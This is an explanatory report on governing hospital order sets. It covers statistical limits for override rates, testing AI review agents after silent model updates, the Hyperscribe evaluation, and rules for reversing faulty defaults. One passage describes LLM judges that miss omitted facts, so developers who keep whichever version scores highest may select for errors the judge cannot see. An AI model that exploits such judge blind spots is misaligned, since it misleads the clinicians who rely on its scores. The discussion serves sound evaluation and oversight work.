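| Orders for the same condition placed outside the set | Something is missing or hard to find | The set is more complete |
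| Pharmacists' corrections per 1,000 orders | The new dose or instructions cause errors | There are fewer errors, or pharmacists are busier |
| Bleeding, clots and other adverse events | The change may be harming patients | Patients are safer, or staff are reporting less |

Each measure has to be read alongside the others because a fall in one can reflect an improvement or a problem. A clinician interviewed for *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, a 2026 study of two Chinese hospitals, explained why doctors order too many tests: "The large panel is one click and the thoughtful choice is ten clicks." A wrong default will still have a low override rate if it takes ten clicks to change.

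Rates also vary from week to week by chance, so the owner needs to know how large a change deserves attention. Suppose clinicians place 400 orders a week from a line and usually change its default 10% of the time. If the orders are independent, the limits are as follows.

- Standard error: √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points
- Upper limit: 10% + 3 × 1.5% = **14.5%**, or 58 changed orders
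- Lower limit: 10% − 3 × 1.5% = **5.5%**, or 22 changed orders

If the rate exceeds 14.5% in a week, the owner should investigate, but may not need to reverse the change. The owner should check whether the extra changes come from one clinician, one unit or one kind of patient, and what clinicians are choosing instead. If most of them are lowering the same dose, the default is probably too high.

Even when nothing is wrong, about one week in 600 would exceed the upper limit, so a hospital monitoring 100 such lines would get about nine false alarms a year. The true number is likely higher because orders are not fully independent. For example, a few new residents with the same habit can shift the rate for a whole week. If past weeks varied more than the formula predicts, the hospital should base its limits on that past variation instead.

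Rarely used order sets need longer counting periods. With 40 orders a week, the upper limit would be about 24%, so the override rate could double without crossing it. Counting by month or quarter narrows the limits but delays the warning.

A weekly limit is also slow to catch small shifts. If the true override rate rose from 10% to 11.5%, it would take about eight months on average for a week to exceed 14.5%. A cumulative-sum chart is faster because it adds up small differences over time. In this example, the number of changed orders would rise from the usual 40 a week to 46. Each week, the software subtracts 43, the midpoint, from the number of changed orders and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm set at a total of 30 would typically catch the shift in about ten weeks, but would give somewhat more false alarms than the weekly limit.

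A new default has no history from which to calculate a usual rate, so the hospital can estimate one from last year's prescriptions and replace the estimate with actual data after about two months. Someone should check a sample of the early orders before that replacement. Otherwise, the chart's baseline will include any problems that were present from the start.

Serious adverse events are too rare to monitor with weekly limits, so a pharmacist or physician should review each one that could plausibly involve the change, starting with the first.

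### When the agents change

A released order set stays the same until someone edits it, but the agents that review order sets can change without edits to their code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the main causes: the vendor releases a new version of the model, someone rewrites the instructions or the search method, or the collection of source documents changes. An agent that used to flag a missing blood thinner might stop flagging it after any of these changes.

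A user may not know that anything has changed. In a small test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by the Claude Sonnet 4 model passed every check one day, but code from the same model failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the vendor had changed something users couldn't see. Language models also give different answers to the same request by chance, so one failure can't show whether the vendor changed anything.

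*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how far an update changes a system's decisions:

*D* = the share of cases in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

Suppose the old and new versions review the same 100 order sets, with 10,000 lines in total, and reach different verdicts on 300. The disagreement rate, *D*, is then 3%, and a pharmacist can read those 300 lines instead of all 10,000. Some differences may be improvements. The hospital should also run the old version twice, because if the two runs differ on 200 lines, most of the 300 may be ordinary variation. *D* doesn't count cases in which both versions would change a dose but propose different ones, so software should compare the proposed doses too.

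The most detailed account of testing such updates is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). It covers Hyperscribe, an agent from the EHR company Canvas Medical that turns recorded patient visits into chart entries and draft orders. The developers report running each new version on the same 823 cases before release. Twenty clinicians had written two scoring guides per case, 1,646 in all, and a language model used them to score each version's notes.

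*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers checked the scoring guides. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes for a case. The guide counted as valid only if, over three runs, the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

Median scores for the first four versions stayed between 83% and 84%, despite new instructions and a new way of structuring the output. The fifth version used newer language models and scored 95%. The sixth assigned simpler steps to smaller models, which cut costs by an estimated 20–30% without lowering the score. Without a fixed set of cases, the developers could easily have credited their new instructions with improvements that came from the newer models.

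Doctors' comments in live use revealed other problems, such as the agent recording a father's psychiatric history as the patient's own. Because the developers had logged each step separately, they could trace this error to vague instructions about who was speaking. Over three months, error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, but there were only 107 comments, mostly from early adopters.

The Hyperscribe tests measured how faithfully the agent recorded a visit, not whether the treatment was right, and clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to score. A median can also hide a few dangerous failures. Canvas Medical funded the work, and its staff led it.

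*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) warns that if developers use a language model as the judge and keep whichever version it scores highest, they may select for errors the judge can't detect. The paper cites a test in which eight judge designs could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. A person should therefore check for omissions.

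Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a final test on fresh cases, with reviewers who don't know which version produced each answer. Hyperscribe's developers reused the same cases for seven versions, so they may have gradually tailored the system to those cases.

The judge can change too. The hospital can check for this by having it score old answers again. If the scores differ, the judge has changed, whether or not the agents have.

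A hospital could reuse its planted-error test to check updates, with about 100 order sets and a few dozen new ones each time. It should run the test before any planned update and once a month to catch unannounced ones. Hyperscribe's tests cost about $3,600 per version, mostly because each version wrote 8,230 notes. At Vanderbilt's cost per order set, running the agents on 100 would cost less than $60, plus the pharmacist's time.

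If a new version of the model misses a dangerous error that the old one caught, the hospital should keep the old one until someone finds out why. If it can't because the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the agents should stop reviewing high-risk drugs. The hospital should also record which version produced each suggestion, so that it can recheck a version's suggestions if that version turns out to be faulty.

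### When to reverse a change

The owner should know before release what will trigger a reversal, because it is harder to judge calmly once people have invested months in a change. Reasonable rules for an order set might be:

- Reverse immediately if the dose, drug, route or patient group is wrong, or if a serious injury probably resulted from the change.
- Pause the release to further units if overrides or pharmacists' corrections cross their limits and nobody can explain why within a few days.
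- Keep the change but correct it if the problem is minor, such as a confusing label.

A hospital doesn't need to prove harm before reversing a change to the default order for a dangerous drug. If the old default was safe, reversing the change by mistake causes some inconvenience, while waiting a week could lead to several more injuries.

Hiding or unticking a faulty line is often better than restoring the old version of an order set, which may contain a discontinued drug or lack another correction made at the same time as the faulty change. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* also warns that suddenly restoring an earlier AI system can disrupt clinicians who have adapted to the new one. Similarly, if nurses have come to rely on an order set to start a blood thinner and that line disappears overnight, some patients may not get the drug. Staff therefore need notice of the reversal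 as well as the release.

Reversing a change can work quickly, as when platelet testing fell back to its earlier level after one hospital undid its default. But the reversal affects only new orders placed from the hospital's own template. Orders that doctors have already signed continue, as do prescriptions that patients have taken home. Some clinicians may have saved a personal copy of the order set with the faulty default, so an analyst has to find and correct those copies.

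### Finding the patients already affected

Suppose someone set the apixaban duration in the knee-replacement order set to 35 days, the duration for hip replacement, instead of 12. The error was live for 60 days, and one patient a day received apixaban from the set. An analyst can list every order placed from the faulty version, remove those in which the surgeon corrected the duration, and sort the rest by date. If no surgeon corrected it, the 60 patients fall into three groups.

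| Days since starting apixaban | Patients | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | 12 | A corrected stop date |
| 13 to 35 | 23 | A call today, since they should have stopped |
| More than 35 | 25 | A check for bleeding during the extra weeks |

A clinician should make the calls, because some patients may have another reason to keep taking the drug. The analyst should also look for the same error in other order sets, particularly if the agents proposed it.

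Missing orders are harder to trace. If a change accidentally removed apixaban from the knee-replacement order set, searching for apixaban orders would find only the patients who received it. The analyst would have to start with everyone who had a knee replacement while the change was in effect and look for those with no clot prevention of any kind.

Both searches depend on knowing exactly what the order set contained on each date. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the staff's manual log of changes had no entry for the lead-test fault, and the automatic log did not work properly. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. A hospital should have software save every version of an order set with the date, time and name of the person who released it, and should check once a year that an analyst can retrieve an old version.
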